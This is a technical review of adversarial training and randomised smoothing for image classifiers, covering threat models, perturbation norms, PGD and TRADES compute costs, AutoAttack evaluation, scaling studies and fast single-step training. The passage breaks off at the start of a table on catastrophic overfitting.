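# Adversarial training and randomised smoothing: what they cost and which attackers they assume

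## The two defences and the threat model they assume

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Adversarial training and randomised smoothing are the two best-known defences against such inputs. In adversarial training, the developer alters the training inputs the way an attacker would and trains the model to answer correctly anyway. In randomised smoothing, the operator runs a trained model on many noisy copies of each input and returns the most frequent answer. Researchers developed both mainly on image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work.

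The usual illustration of an adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a speckle too faint for a person to see and passed the result to GoogLeNet, an image classifier. GoogLeNet classified the altered panda as a gibbon, according to *Adversarial Examples* (2017). No pixel value changed by more than 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts it to real numbers.

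Finding the speckle took one calculation. A model's loss is a number that measures how wrong its answer is, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change makes the loss grow. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every value by the same amount ε in its harmful direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

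Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and L the loss. They named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

They explain that it works because tiny changes add up. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, so at ε = 0.007 the sum rises by about 1,054 times the average weight. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels, because its expected effect on the sum is zero. They argue that this reasoning extends to deep networks, which are not linear, because designers keep them close to linear to make them easier to train.

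### What a threat model states

Calling a model "robust" means little without specifying the attacker. A threat model states in writing what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. An attacker with no limits could flip bits in the model's weights, or change the panda photograph until it really did show something else.

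*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) formally defines two common attacker goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier's answer, C(x′), differs from the correct label y. A targeted attack succeeds only if C(x′) equals a particular wrong label the attacker chose in advance. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so a defence that stops all untargeted attacks also stops all targeted ones. Some applications need less protection. The operator of a malware detector, for example, may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, and hardly at all about the reverse.

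An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker has the model, its weights and the details of the defence, to black-box, where the attacker can at most send queries and see the answers. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds grey-box for the cases in between and no-box for an attacker without even direct access. Researchers usually test in the white-box setting because it permits the strongest attacks. Kerckhoffs' principle, an older argument from cryptography, also supports this choice, since it holds that a defender should assume the enemy knows the mechanism. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a secret only if the defender can replace it easily and an attacker cannot extract it through queries. Random numbers that the defender draws afresh at each prediction meet both conditions, so in randomised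 smoothing the attacker may know exactly how much noise the defender adds but not the particular draw.

The third part is the set of permitted changes. For each input, the perturbation set contains every altered version that the attacker is assumed to be able to submit. Its size is the perturbation budget ε, in some stated measure of distance. *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching* (2022) sets out all three parts for an image classifier, and a complete statement along those lines, with the usual budget for small images, could read:

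The attacker wants the classifier to give any wrong label to an image that it would otherwise label correctly. The attacker knows the architecture, weights, training data and defence, and can compute gradients through the model and the defence. Only the random numbers that the defence draws afresh for each query are hidden. The attacker sets pixel values directly and may change any number of them by up to 8/255 each, provided they stay between 0 and 1. The attacker acts only after training and cannot alter the training data, the weights or the software around the model.

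Many attacks fall outside this threat model. Rotating a picture usually changes many values by more than 8/255, putting a sticker in front of the camera changes a few values enormously, and slipping bad examples into the training data violates the assumption that the attacker cannot tamper with it. These are unforeseen attacks, meaning that they lie outside the perturbation set or outside the knowledge or goal that the threat model assumes. Under the convention set out by Carlini and colleagues, such an attack is useful research but not a "break" of the defence, since the defender never claimed to withstand it. That is fair to the defence's inventors, but someone who has deployed the classifier loses just as much whether or not the attack counts as a break.

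An adaptive attack stays inside the threat model and exploits what the attacker knows about the defence. For example, some defences distort the model's gradients, so gradient-based attacks fail to find adversarial examples that still exist. An attacker who knows this can switch to a different loss function, or recover usable gradients by querying the model. Carlini and colleagues consider testing a defence only against non-adaptive attacks to be of very limited use.

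### Measuring the change

Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software then rescales it to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore means eight levels: a value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, 3,072 in all. The attacker may move all of them at once. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the perturbation set as

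$$\mathcal{S} = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255\}$$

where δ is the list of changes and the double bars with the subscript ∞ denote the ℓ∞ norm, the largest single change in the list. This is the running case in what follows. Three other measures are common, and each gives the attacker a different kind of freedom.

| Norm | Size of the change δ | Example budget | What the attacker can do with it |
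|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | largest absolute change to any value | 8/255 | move every value by up to 8 levels |
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 1.0 | move one value by 255 levels, or 1,000 values by 8 |
| ℓ1 | sum of absolute changes | 1.0 | move one value by 255 levels, or 100 values by 2 |
| ℓ0 | number of values changed | 10 | set ten values to anything |

The ℓ2 row comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), which adds two intermediate cases, changing ten pixels by 80 levels each or 100 pixels by 25. Its arithmetic treats a pixel as a single number. An ℓ1 budget runs out much sooner as the attacker spreads it. Over 1,000 values, a budget of 1.0 allows a change of about a quarter of a level each, which an 8-bit file cannot store. For ℓ0, which is not strictly a norm, *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples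 with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a sticker in a self-driving car's field of view. A change in lighting is closer to the ℓ∞ case, with small changes spread over the whole picture.

A budget is therefore meaningful only with its norm. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 each allow changes that the other forbids. An attacker with the ℓ∞ budget can shift all 3,072 values of an image by 8 levels, but that change has an ℓ2 size of (8/255) × √3,072, or about 1.74. The ℓ2 budget allows an attacker to turn one black value fully white, which is a change of 255 levels.

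Norm bounds assume that a small enough change leaves the correct label unchanged. This mostly holds, but there are exceptions even at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where Bartoldson and colleagues estimate from a small human study that roughly 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their original label for people either. Norm bounds also describe real attackers poorly. Carlini and colleagues call norm-bounded threat models "highly limited", but defend them because they are precise enough to work with and because a model that fails against these small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. However, a model that withstands these small changes may still fail against more realistic attacks.

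### Where the two defences came from

Adversarial training is about as old as the study of adversarial examples in deep networks. Researchers had already tried training on a mixture of clean and altered images, but each altered image required a slow optimisation. FGSM made altered images quick to compute, and Goodfellow and colleagues used it to generate fresh ones against the current version of the model throughout training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave the method its current form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They first fix the perturbation set, then look for weights that keep the loss low on the worst input in that set. They search for such inputs with projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step version of FGSM that pulls the image back into the perturbation set after each gradient step.

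Randomised smoothing grew out of differential privacy, which adds noise to a database query so that altering one record can barely change the distribution of results. Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. Their system, PixelDP, adds noise inside the network, runs it repeatedly and averages the scores. From the averages they could prove that no small change to the image would alter the answer. Cohen and colleagues did without differential privacy. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ (the noise level) to the input of any base classifier, and the smoothed classifier returns the answer that the base classifier is most likely to give under that noise. They proved a much larger guarantee than PixelDP's, and showed that nobody can improve on it without knowing more about the base classifier than the probabilities of its answers under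 noise.

Adversarial training is an empirical defence, which means the evidence of robustness is that particular attacks failed. Mądry and colleagues describe a guarantee that would hold if the loss were small for every input in the perturbation set, since no permitted attack could then succeed. But PGD only samples that set. They found that it reached similar loss values from many random starting points, and conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would do no better, though they conceded that isolated worse points might exist. Randomised smoothing is a certified defence, which means the operator computes a certificate for each input. The certificate is a proof that the answer stays constant within some distance of the input, called the certified radius, whatever method the attacker uses. In randomised smoothing, the proof has a small, chosen probability of error because the operator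 estimates the vote from a finite sample.

A certificate shows that the classifier's answer stays the same for nearby inputs, not that it is correct. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) give the extreme example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input with a probability of 0.75. Every input gets a certificate, but the classifier is useless. They also point out that an already attacked image can receive a certificate for its wrong label.

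### The unit of cost

A forward pass is one run of a model on one input, and F is the computation it takes. A backward pass computes gradients by going through the layers in reverse order. Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla, in Epoch AI's *backward forward FLOP ratio*, count two matrix products in the backward pass at each layer after the first, one to get the gradient for the weights and one to carry the gradient on towards the input, each taking about as much computation as the layer's forward step. Computing gradients for both input and weights therefore adds about 2F. An attacker who wants to change only the image can skip the first product, so the backward pass takes about 1F.

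A standard training step therefore takes about 3F of compute per example (1F forward, 2F back), and one step of PGD takes about 2F. Classifying N noisy copies takes N × F. The figure of 2F for the backward pass is typical of deep networks trained on large batches; Hobbhahn and Sevilla found backward-to-forward ratios from 1 to 3 in less typical cases. F also varies between models. Mądry and colleagues found that robust networks need considerably more capacity than ordinary ones, so 10F on one network can be much more compute than 10F on another.

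### Robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. A stronger attack within the same perturbation set can only lower this share, so any measured value is an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the best possible attacker. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. It gives a lower limit on the model's accuracy against any attack within that radius.

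For years each research group chose and tuned its own attacks, so a poorly chosen or tuned attack could make a defence look stronger than it was. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the ordinary cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that still works when a model is extremely confident. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and searches at random with up to 5,000 queries. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

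Using a variety of attacks matters more than the strength of any one attack. One CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's tests had an accuracy of 89.48% under the first attack and 0.00% under the second. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for all but one of 49 published models, and the gap exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them.

Such a test takes a lot of computation. For an image that withstands every attack, the first attack runs 100 steps at 2F each, or 200F. The second runs 100 steps against each of nine target labels, or 1,800F, and Square Attack adds 5,000F. FAB also runs 100 steps against each of nine targets and uses at least as much computation per step as the PGD attacks, so the total for the image is at least 8,800F.

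Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and say explicitly that it is not the ultimate attack. Its four attacks are fixed, so it cannot replace an adaptive attack designed for a particular defence. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, reflects this limit. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), each entry lists the accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best known value.

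## How adversarial training works and what it costs

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training examples small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small on the worst version of each example that the attacker could submit. Mądry and colleagues write this as two nested problems:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

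Here S is the perturbation set, and E is the average over images x and their labels y. The inner problem represents the attacker, who looks for the permitted change δ that most increases the loss on a given image. In the outer problem, the developer adjusts the weights θ to reduce that worst loss. Changing the weights also changes which δ is worst, so the developer has to repeat the search each time an image is used in training. This search accounts for most of the extra computation in a training step.

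The assumed attacker enters the objective only through S, so the resulting weights come with no promise about any change outside it.

### One training step

Solving the inner problem exactly is impractical for a large network, so developers approximate it with PGD. Bartoldson and colleagues use K = 10 gradient steps of size α = 2/255 inside a budget of ε = 8/255. With those settings, the training program does the following for each image in a batch:

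1. It draws a random change δ⁰, with every entry between −8/255 and 8/255, and adds it to the image.
2. It runs the model forward on the altered image, computes the loss, and works backward to get the gradient for every pixel value. It then moves each value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. It pulls any value that has strayed more than 8/255 from the original back to that limit. This is the projection. It also keeps every value between 0 and 1. Steps 2 and 3 run ten times.
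4. It treats the finished image as an ordinary training example, with the original label, and updates the weights to lower the loss on it.

In symbols, each pass through steps 2 and 3 is

$$\delta^{t} = \mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}\!\left(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta^{t-1}, y)\big)\right)$$

For example, the budget lets a pixel value of 100 move between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient keeps pointing upward, the value goes to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. It stays there until the gradient changes sign. Ten steps of two levels cover 20 levels, more than the 16 between the two limits, so every value can reach either limit from any start. With a much smaller step size α, most of the perturbation set would be out of reach.

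Mądry and colleagues found that the loss rose quickly and then levelled off after a small number of attack steps. They trained their CIFAR-10 network with seven steps. They used only one random start per image, because each image gets a new start in the next epoch (one full pass through the training data). Longer attacks still fooled the network more often. It classified 50.0% of test images correctly under a 7-step attack and 45.8% under a 20-step one.

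Step 4 simplifies the weight gradient by treating δ as fixed, although the worst δ changes when the weights do. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this when the loss is smooth and δ really is the worst change. Neither condition holds exactly here, because common network components put kinks in the loss and PGD finds only an approximate worst case. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this and rely instead on their observation that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily throughout training.

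### The TRADES loss

In the procedure above, the model trains only on altered images. TRADES, a loss function that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, brings the clean image back in. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, write it as

$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\,\ell(f(x),y) + \beta \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \ell_{KL}\big(f(x), f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

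where f(x) is the model's output for the image, read as a probability for each class. The term ℓ(f(x), y) is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The term with the subscript KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another and is zero when they match. It penalises the model for changing its answer under attack, whether or not the clean answer was right, and the label y plays no part in it. The attack that goes with TRADES therefore pushes the output away from the model's own clean output. The weight β sets how much the developer cares about stability relative to clean accuracy, and Bartoldson and colleagues use 5.

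The effect of TRADES depends on the network, so a β that suits one network may not suit another. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared TRADES at β = 1 with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10. On ResNet-18, a fairly small network, TRADES raised clean accuracy from 84.32% to 87.88% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.37% to 40.32%. On the larger WRN-32-10, it raised AutoAttack accuracy from 46.11% to 49.81% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

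### Counting the cost of a step

Each PGD step takes 2F and the weight update takes 3F, the same as a standard training step, so plain adversarial training with K attack steps takes (2K + 3)F per training step. This total doesn't depend on ε or α, so training with a larger ε takes no more compute per training step unless the developer also adds attack steps.

TRADES takes slightly more compute. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate the total for ten attack steps. The attack needs the model's output on the clean image for comparison, which takes 1F, and the ten steps take 20F. The loss then requires forward passes on the clean and attacked images, which take 2F together. The backward pass covers both images, so it takes 4F instead of 2F. The total is 27F, nine times a standard step, and an automatic operation counter gave them the same figure. They add that reusing the clean output from the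 attack would save 1F.

| Training method | Attack steps | Attack | Weight update | Total | Relative to standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 0 | 3F | 3F | 1 |
| Plain adversarial | 3 | 6F | 3F | 9F | 3 |
| Plain adversarial | 7 | 14F | 3F | 17F | 5.7 |
| Plain adversarial | 10 | 20F | 3F | 23F | 7.7 |
| TRADES | 10 | 21F | 6F | 27F | 9 |
| Plain adversarial | 20 | 40F | 3F | 43F | 14.3 |

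The number of attack steps has the largest effect on training compute, so developers reduce it first. In *Generalist++*, Wang and colleagues used ten steps on CIFAR-10 but only three on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Single-step training reduces compute further but introduces its own failures.

Measured slowdowns can be much smaller than the table's estimates. *Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) timed ResNet-50 training on one RTX 4090D graphics card with batches of 128 images. An epoch took 19.25 seconds with standard training and 123.85 seconds with a 20-step attack. That is 6.4 times as long, compared with the 14.3 times expected from the count. Over 100 epochs, training would take about three and a half hours instead of 32 minutes.

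They do not explain the difference, but a likely cause is work that takes the same time with or without an attack. In either case, the program loads, crops and flips the images, copies them to the card and writes the new weights once per batch. Suppose this fixed work takes h seconds per epoch and one forward pass over the data takes p seconds. Then h + 3p = 19.25 and h + 43p = 123.85, which gives p ≈ 2.6 and h ≈ 11.4. On this account, fixed work took up more than half of the standard epoch, which made standard training look slow. A larger network spends a greater share of its time on forward and backward passes, so its ratio of adversarial to standard training time should be closer to the ratio predicted by counting passes. Using a ratio measured on a small network to estimate the time for a large run will therefore probably give too low a figure.

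### Larger networks and far more data

The factor of nine applies to one image shown once to one network. Adversarial training also works best with a bigger network and many more images, which together add far more compute than the attack does.

Mądry and colleagues give a geometric explanation for why robust classifiers need bigger networks. A robust classifier has to separate boxes with sides of length 2ε, one around each point, rather than just the points themselves, and this takes a more complicated boundary. When they trained a very small network against PGD on handwritten digits, it assigned every image to the same class, although it could learn the task well from clean images. The worst-case loss fell as they repeatedly doubled the network's size.

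Most later work on CIFAR-10 uses WideResNets, whose names give their depth and width. WRN-70-16, for example, has 70 layers and is 16 times as wide as the basic design. Debenedetti and colleagues measured 10.5 billion operations for one forward pass of WRN-28-10, which has 36 million parameters, and 77.6 billion for WRN-70-16, which has 266 million. An adversarially trained model answers each query with a single forward pass, whereas randomised smoothing needs many. But the larger network still needs 7.4 times as many operations as the smaller one for every query.

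Developers can somewhat reduce the compute needed to run a model by using more in training. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a developer can use a network half the size of the most training-efficient one and make up for it with about 10% more training compute, spent on extra data. They also trained a WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters that reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the previous record-holder they compared it with, a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters. The smaller model also took less than a third of the compute to run.

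More data matters because adversarial training overfits in a way that developers would not expect from ordinary training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the pattern on a ResNet-18 trained with 10-step PGD. Robust accuracy on the test set peaks just after the developer first lowers the learning rate (the size of the weight updates), then falls significantly as the model keeps training on the same images. One remedy is to stop early. Debenedetti and colleagues decide when to stop by attacking a sample of test images with 40-step PGD during training.

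The other remedy is to add new images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so developers train an image generator and use its output as extra data. Debenedetti and colleagues used one million generated images. The best model from Bartoldson and colleagues, a WRN-94-16, was trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, compared with 5 million in a conventional 100-epoch run on CIFAR-10. Seven in every eight were synthetic, drawn from a pool of 300 million distinct images, and the rest were real photographs.

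Standard training of WRN-28-10 for 100 epochs takes roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁷ operations. The attack and the TRADES loss multiply this by 9, using a network the size of WRN-70-16 multiplies it by 7.4, and processing 500 million images instead of 5 million multiplies it by 100. Together, these factors increase compute about 6,700-fold, to about 10²¹ operations. Bartoldson and colleagues report over 10²¹ for their best model, which uses a still larger network.

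### What the best models achieve

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, at the 8/255 budget used throughout, has risen substantially since 2017. The older rows below come from a late-2020 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard. The newest row comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of 186 robust models on that leaderboard.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 with standard training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
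| Mądry and colleagues, first published in 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Leader in late 2020 (WRN-70-16) | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 (WRN-94-16) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Leader in Bunzel's survey, July 2026 (MeanSparse WRN-94-16) | 93.6% | 75.28% |

Progress has slowed. The record rose by almost 22 points between the model of Mądry and colleagues and late 2020, but by less than ten since then, even with much more compute. The leading model in Bunzel's survey has the same architecture as the 2024 one, and the survey lists no CIFAR-10 entries from after 2024. The leading model still misclassifies about one image in four under attack, including the 6.4% it gets wrong without any attack.

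Stronger attacks could still lower any of these figures. *RobustBench* (2020) flags leaderboard entries for which AutoAttack may be unreliable and invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks.

ImageNet is harder, and its leaderboard uses half the budget, 4/255. The 30 robust ImageNet models that Bunzel examined average 46.69% accuracy under attack and 73.12% on clean images. The ten most robust average 77.94% on clean images. In *Generalist++*, Wang and colleagues report that a WRN-50-2 with plain adversarial training reached 68.46% on clean images and 38.14% under attack on a sample of 5,000.

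### The loss of accuracy on clean inputs

A robust model makes more mistakes than a standard one when nobody is attacking it. Most deployed systems are rarely attacked, so a small drop in clean accuracy can matter more than a large gain under attack. In an early example from Mądry and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy on ordinary images with standard training and 87.3% with adversarial training, so its error rate rose from 4.8% to 12.7%.

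Publications on robust models rarely report how the same network would have performed with standard training. Bunzel worked this out by comparing each robust model with a standard one of the same or a closely related architecture, and also with the best standard model on record. The last two columns give the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Against a similar architecture | Against the best standard model |
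|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −7.59 | −12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −3.50 | −7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −17.47 | −29.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −8.52 | −17.88 |

The comparison by architecture comes closer to isolating the effect of adversarial training, but it is rough. For about half of the models, Bunzel found no published figure for the exact architecture and used one for a related architecture. Excluding those models changes the CIFAR-100 gap to 13.96 points and the other gaps by about half a point or less. The comparison may also favour the robust models, because some of them were trained on extra images and, for ImageNet, Bunzel chose standard weights from an older training recipe over an improved one.

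Adversarial training reduces performance most on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 in images of the same size. Someone who reads only CIFAR-10 results will underestimate the loss on a task with many similar classes.

The best CIFAR-10 models now lose much less accuracy on clean images than the average. The ten most robust reach 93.65%, 5.85 points below the best standard model at 99.50%. They still misclassify nearly thirteen times as many clean images, about 6.4% against 0.5%.

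Part of the loss of clean accuracy may be unavoidable. *Ignition Phase*, by Wang and colleagues, builds on a 2019 explanation by Ilyas and colleagues. Images contain patterns, often ones people don't notice, that predict the label well but that a tiny change can erase or reverse. A standard model uses these patterns to gain accuracy. Adversarial training teaches the model to ignore them, which leaves it with less information for classifying clean images. This would explain why there is a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness even in large networks, though more data and larger networks have clearly narrowed the gap.

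### Whether more compute would solve it

Two groups trained hundreds of models each to find out how robustness grows with compute, and the difference between their results is instructive.

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 models on CIFAR-10, using more than 10,000 GPU hours. They varied the loss, the size of the WideResNet, the number of attack steps from 1 to 10, the length of training, and whether the training data included a million synthetic images. They then fitted a power law to the best AutoAttack accuracy at each level of compute and found an exponent of 0.01. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies accuracy by about 1.023, which would take a model from 60% to 61.4%. Carbon emissions grew almost in proportion to compute, with an exponent of 0.95.

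Taken literally, that curve implies that reaching 73.71% would take hundreds of millions of times as much compute as the best model in the study, which reached 60.14%. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% within a year or so. The most compute-intensive recipe that Debenedetti and colleagues tried, WRN-70-16 with ten attack steps and 400 epochs, comes to about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations by the count above, if each epoch covers 50,000 images. The record model used perhaps a few dozen times as much. The main change was the increase from one million synthetic images to 300 million. Debenedetti and colleagues had seen a hint of this, since their models with synthetic data improved noticeably faster with compute than those without. Their curve describes how performance improves with compute when the supply of images is nearly fixed.

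They also rebuilt the training set-up behind a model with a reported AutoAttack accuracy of 63.58%, but got 59.92% despite carefully checking the code and settings. Small implementation details can apparently change accuracy by more than three points, which is as much as the 2024 record gained over its predecessor.

Bartoldson and colleagues designed their study around the data. They trained eight WideResNets, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images each. The images came from seven generator settings, ranging from poor to very good, and each model saw almost every image only once. With the final large models this made 238 training runs and over 10²² operations. To the results they fitted a formula for the loss on a mixture of clean and attacked test images:

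$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images, while α and β are fitted exponents, unrelated to the step size and the TRADES weight. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E′ is the loss that remains when both are infinite. B′ and E′ depend on the quality of the synthetic images, and better images lower the loss. The fit also predicted the loss on two sets of synthetic images that were not used in the fit.

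The formula implies that, with good synthetic images, a developer should enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate. It also implies that earlier record attempts used networks that were too large for the number of images they were trained on. Correcting this imbalance matched the earlier record with 20% less training compute.

The formula also predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate as about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. At the same rate, the 10²¹ operations of a record run would take one such processor about four weeks.

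The estimate of 10³⁰ operations should be treated with caution, because the largest run behind the fitted formula used about 2.5 × 10²⁰, more than nine orders of magnitude fewer. The estimate also assumes that the method stays the same, with WideResNets, ten-step attacks and the TRADES loss. Bartoldson and colleagues call for better algorithms and architectures. Their evidence strongly suggests that scaling up the present method is a poor plan, but it cannot show how much compute a different method would need.

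A separate test with people supports the predicted ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had defeated their best model and showed the attacked versions to three people. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy was 90.46%, very close to the ceiling. All three were members of the research team. They also misclassified some of the images before the attack, so the attack did not cause all of their errors.

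By a stricter count, somewhat fewer images, 727 of the 10,000, no longer fit their labels. The team added GPT-4's answers to those of the three people, and counted an attacked image as valid if two of the four gave the original label or if one person gave it with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people and the model chose the same wrong label. The attack had in effect changed the object shown, so it makes little sense to penalise a classifier for missing the original label.

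Removing the 727 flawed images raises the best model's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%. The model trails people by about 17 points either way, so the flawed images do not explain the gap, although they help explain why nobody can score 100% on this test.

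## Cheaper adversarial training and how it fails

Plain adversarial training with ten attack steps takes 23F per image, and the attack accounts for 20F of that. Developers have reduced this by letting the attack share gradients with the weight update, shortening the attack to one step, leaving it out of the early epochs, or starting from an already trained model. The perturbation set and the assumed attacker stay the same. However, an attack that uses less compute finds weaker perturbations, and a model can learn to resist that attack but no others.

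### "Free" adversarial training

PGD training uses separate passes to attack the image and to update the weights, although one backward pass can produce the gradients for both. Shafahi and colleagues used this in 2019 for what they called "free" adversarial training. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) describes the training loop, which computes both gradients on a batch, moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss, clips the total change to the budget and updates the weights. The loop runs repeatedly on each batch, eight times in the CIFAR-10 version. The next batch starts with the changes left over from the previous one, even though its images are different.

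Each repeat takes 3F, the same as a standard training step. The developer divides the number of epochs by the number of repeats, so the total matches that of a standard run with the original number of epochs. Wong and colleagues timed the original programs on their own hardware. Free training took 674 minutes and seven-step PGD training took 4,966.

### Training with a single step

Wong and colleagues returned to FGSM and added a random start. The program shifts each pixel value at random within the budget, then takes one step of 10/255 and clips the result to the budget. A pixel value of 100 might start at 95 and step up to 105, or step down to 85, which the program clips to 92. The attack takes 2F and the update 3F, so a training step takes 5F, about 1.7 times as much as standard training.

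Single-step training reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in just over six minutes on one graphics card, compared with 4,966 minutes for PGD training. Most of that speed-up came from a different network, a learning-rate schedule that needs far fewer epochs, and half-precision arithmetic. With the same improvements, seven-step PGD reached 45% in 17.5 minutes and free training in 17.4, so using a single step made training about 2.8 times faster.

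*Fast Is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) describes single-step training as being as effective as PGD training, but it matches only the PGD accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had published. In longer runs, the single-step model reached 46.06% robust accuracy in 12 minutes and the PGD model 50.69% in 69 minutes. Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) make the same objection in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 2/255, single-step training reached 43.4% in 12 hours on four cards, and free training 43.3% in 52 hours.

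### Warm starts and pretrained models

In *Ignition Phase*, Wang and colleagues replaced the first 10, 20 or 30 of 100 adversarial epochs with standard ones. At the epoch times they measured, this cut total training time by 8.45%, 16.89% or 25.34%. They argue that standard training teaches the network edges, textures and a rough separation of the classes, so adversarial training only has to adjust these features. Robust accuracy rose within a few epochs of the switch to adversarial training.

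Using up to 30 standard epochs did not reduce robust accuracy, which was 40.13% with both 0 and 30 but fell to 39.11% with 40 and 36.8% with 50. With 20 standard epochs, accuracy under AutoAttack hardly changed (36.21% compared with 36.23%) and clean accuracy rose from 70.16% to 72.97%. These baselines are weak, since the 2017 model of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% under AutoAttack. The result may not carry over to a stronger training recipe, or to ImageNet, which Wang and colleagues did not test.

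Robust fine-tuning starts from a model that someone else has trained on a large collection of images. The developer replaces its last layer to match the new classes and then trains it adversarially. Each attack step takes as much compute as before, so any reduction has to come from needing fewer epochs. The attack is still necessary during fine-tuning, because standard pretraining leaves a model with practically no robustness.

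Wang and colleagues tried something close to this with ViT-S, a small vision transformer, starting from public pretrained weights. Its robustness took about ten epochs to catch up after the attack began, compared with about five for convolutional networks. The final ViT-S model was less accurate and less robust than convolutional networks trained from scratch, perhaps because the datasets were small and the settings poorly tuned for it. Wang and colleagues ran all 100 epochs, so the experiment does not show how much time fine-tuning could save.

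### Catastrophic overfitting

In single-step training, accuracy under PGD can fall to near zero within an epoch or two, while accuracy under the single-step attack stays high or even rises. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting, and their CIFAR-10 results show that small changes to the attack can cause it. The last column gives accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and ten random starts.

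| Start of the training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
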